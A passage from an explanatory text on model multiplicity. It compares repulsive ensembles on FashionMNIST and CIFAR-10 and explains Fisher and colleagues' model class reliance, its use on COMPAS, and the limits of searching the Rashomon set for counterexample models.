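D'Angelo and Fortuin also warn that repulsion between weights can create a "false sense of diversity", because networks with different weights can compute the same function. They therefore tested a version in which k compares the networks' outputs on a batch of training data. On a small regression problem with two clusters of data, this version closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights varied too little in the gap between the clusters.

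The table shows results for the simplest form of repulsion on two image datasets, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The disagreement ratio is the networks' average disagreement on unfamiliar images, such as photographs of house numbers, divided by their disagreement on ordinary test images.

| Ensemble | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: disagreement ratio | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: disagreement ratio |
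|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 6.39 | 85.6% | 1.67 |
| Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 6.38 | 85.9% | 1.66 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 6.89 | 84.9% | 1.75 |

Repulsion between weights left the disagreement ratio almost unchanged, which is consistent with the warning. Repulsion between outputs raised it by 5 to 8%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 percentage points.

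Networks trained to give different outputs can still rely on the same features. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) notes that other repulsive methods push networks apart in their internal features or input gradients. Input gradients are more relevant to a consensus on feature attributions.

Even a perfect sample from the posterior could miss rare, extreme networks, so it is better suited to estimating how common disagreement is than to proving that there is none. The posterior also has no sharp cutoff, so an analyst would still have to check that each network is within the tolerance.

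### Searching for a model that breaks the claim

An analyst who wants to test one statement can search directly for a good model that contradicts it. In the example of the 1,000-dimensional ball, 100 random draws almost never include a model that ranks B above A. A search that starts at the center and follows the axis along which A's lead shrinks reaches one after moving a distance of 0.2.

Fisher and colleagues formalized this kind of search for feature importance. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its loss when that feature is scrambled, divided by its normal loss. Model class reliance is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set:

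[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ], over all f in R(ε)

where MR(f) is the reliance of model f. If the maximum is low, no good model relies much on the feature. If the minimum is high, every good model needs it. Both are consensus statements, and they depend on only two models, the ones at the ends of the range.

In the house-price regression, scrambling floor area raises the best model's loss by 0.5. An exact search over the ellipse finds that the change in loss ranges from about −0.04 to 2.74 across good models. Li and colleagues' sampler, which changes one input at a time, would give a range of 0.18 to 0.82. An analyst who relied on that range would wrongly conclude that every good model depends on floor area.

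Fisher and colleagues used the method to study the COMPAS tool, whose formula is secret. They searched a flexible class of models that predict COMPAS scores, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. They had to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, but they didn't need a representative sample of models.

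The search gives a proof only if it finds the true minimum or maximum, or a reliable bound on it, which can be hard even for simple models. For additive models, Zhong and colleagues find a feature's lowest importance with linear programming, which guarantees the best solution, but the same method cannot find its highest importance. For neural networks, even finding the lowest possible loss is an unsolved problem, and Fisher and colleagues describe computing model class reliance as an open problem too.

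Model class reliance gives the range of possible importances, which is what matters for a consensus statement, although *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) criticizes the method for not estimating the importance itself.

A direct search also has to allow for limited data, because a model that is accurate enough in the whole population may narrowly miss the cutoff in a sample. Fisher and colleagues prove that widening the tolerance can account for this. Suppose no model's loss on a single case can differ from the reference model's by more than 1. With 10,000 cases, a search meant to cover the population's Rashomon set with 95% confidence has to raise the tolerance by about 0.029, and it must also allow for error in the measured importance. A tolerance of 0.01 would therefore become about 0.039, almost four times as large. Fisher and colleagues consider such guarantees too wide for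 practical use and instead account for sampling error by repeating the analysis on resampled data.

For neural networks, a diverse sample could provide starting points for a direct search. A search from a single network can stop too early, as adversarial weight perturbation sometimes does, so it would help to start from several networks trained to rely on different inputs. If searches from ten very different networks all fail to refute the claim, that is better evidence for it than agreement among ten networks, because the searches look for counterexamples.
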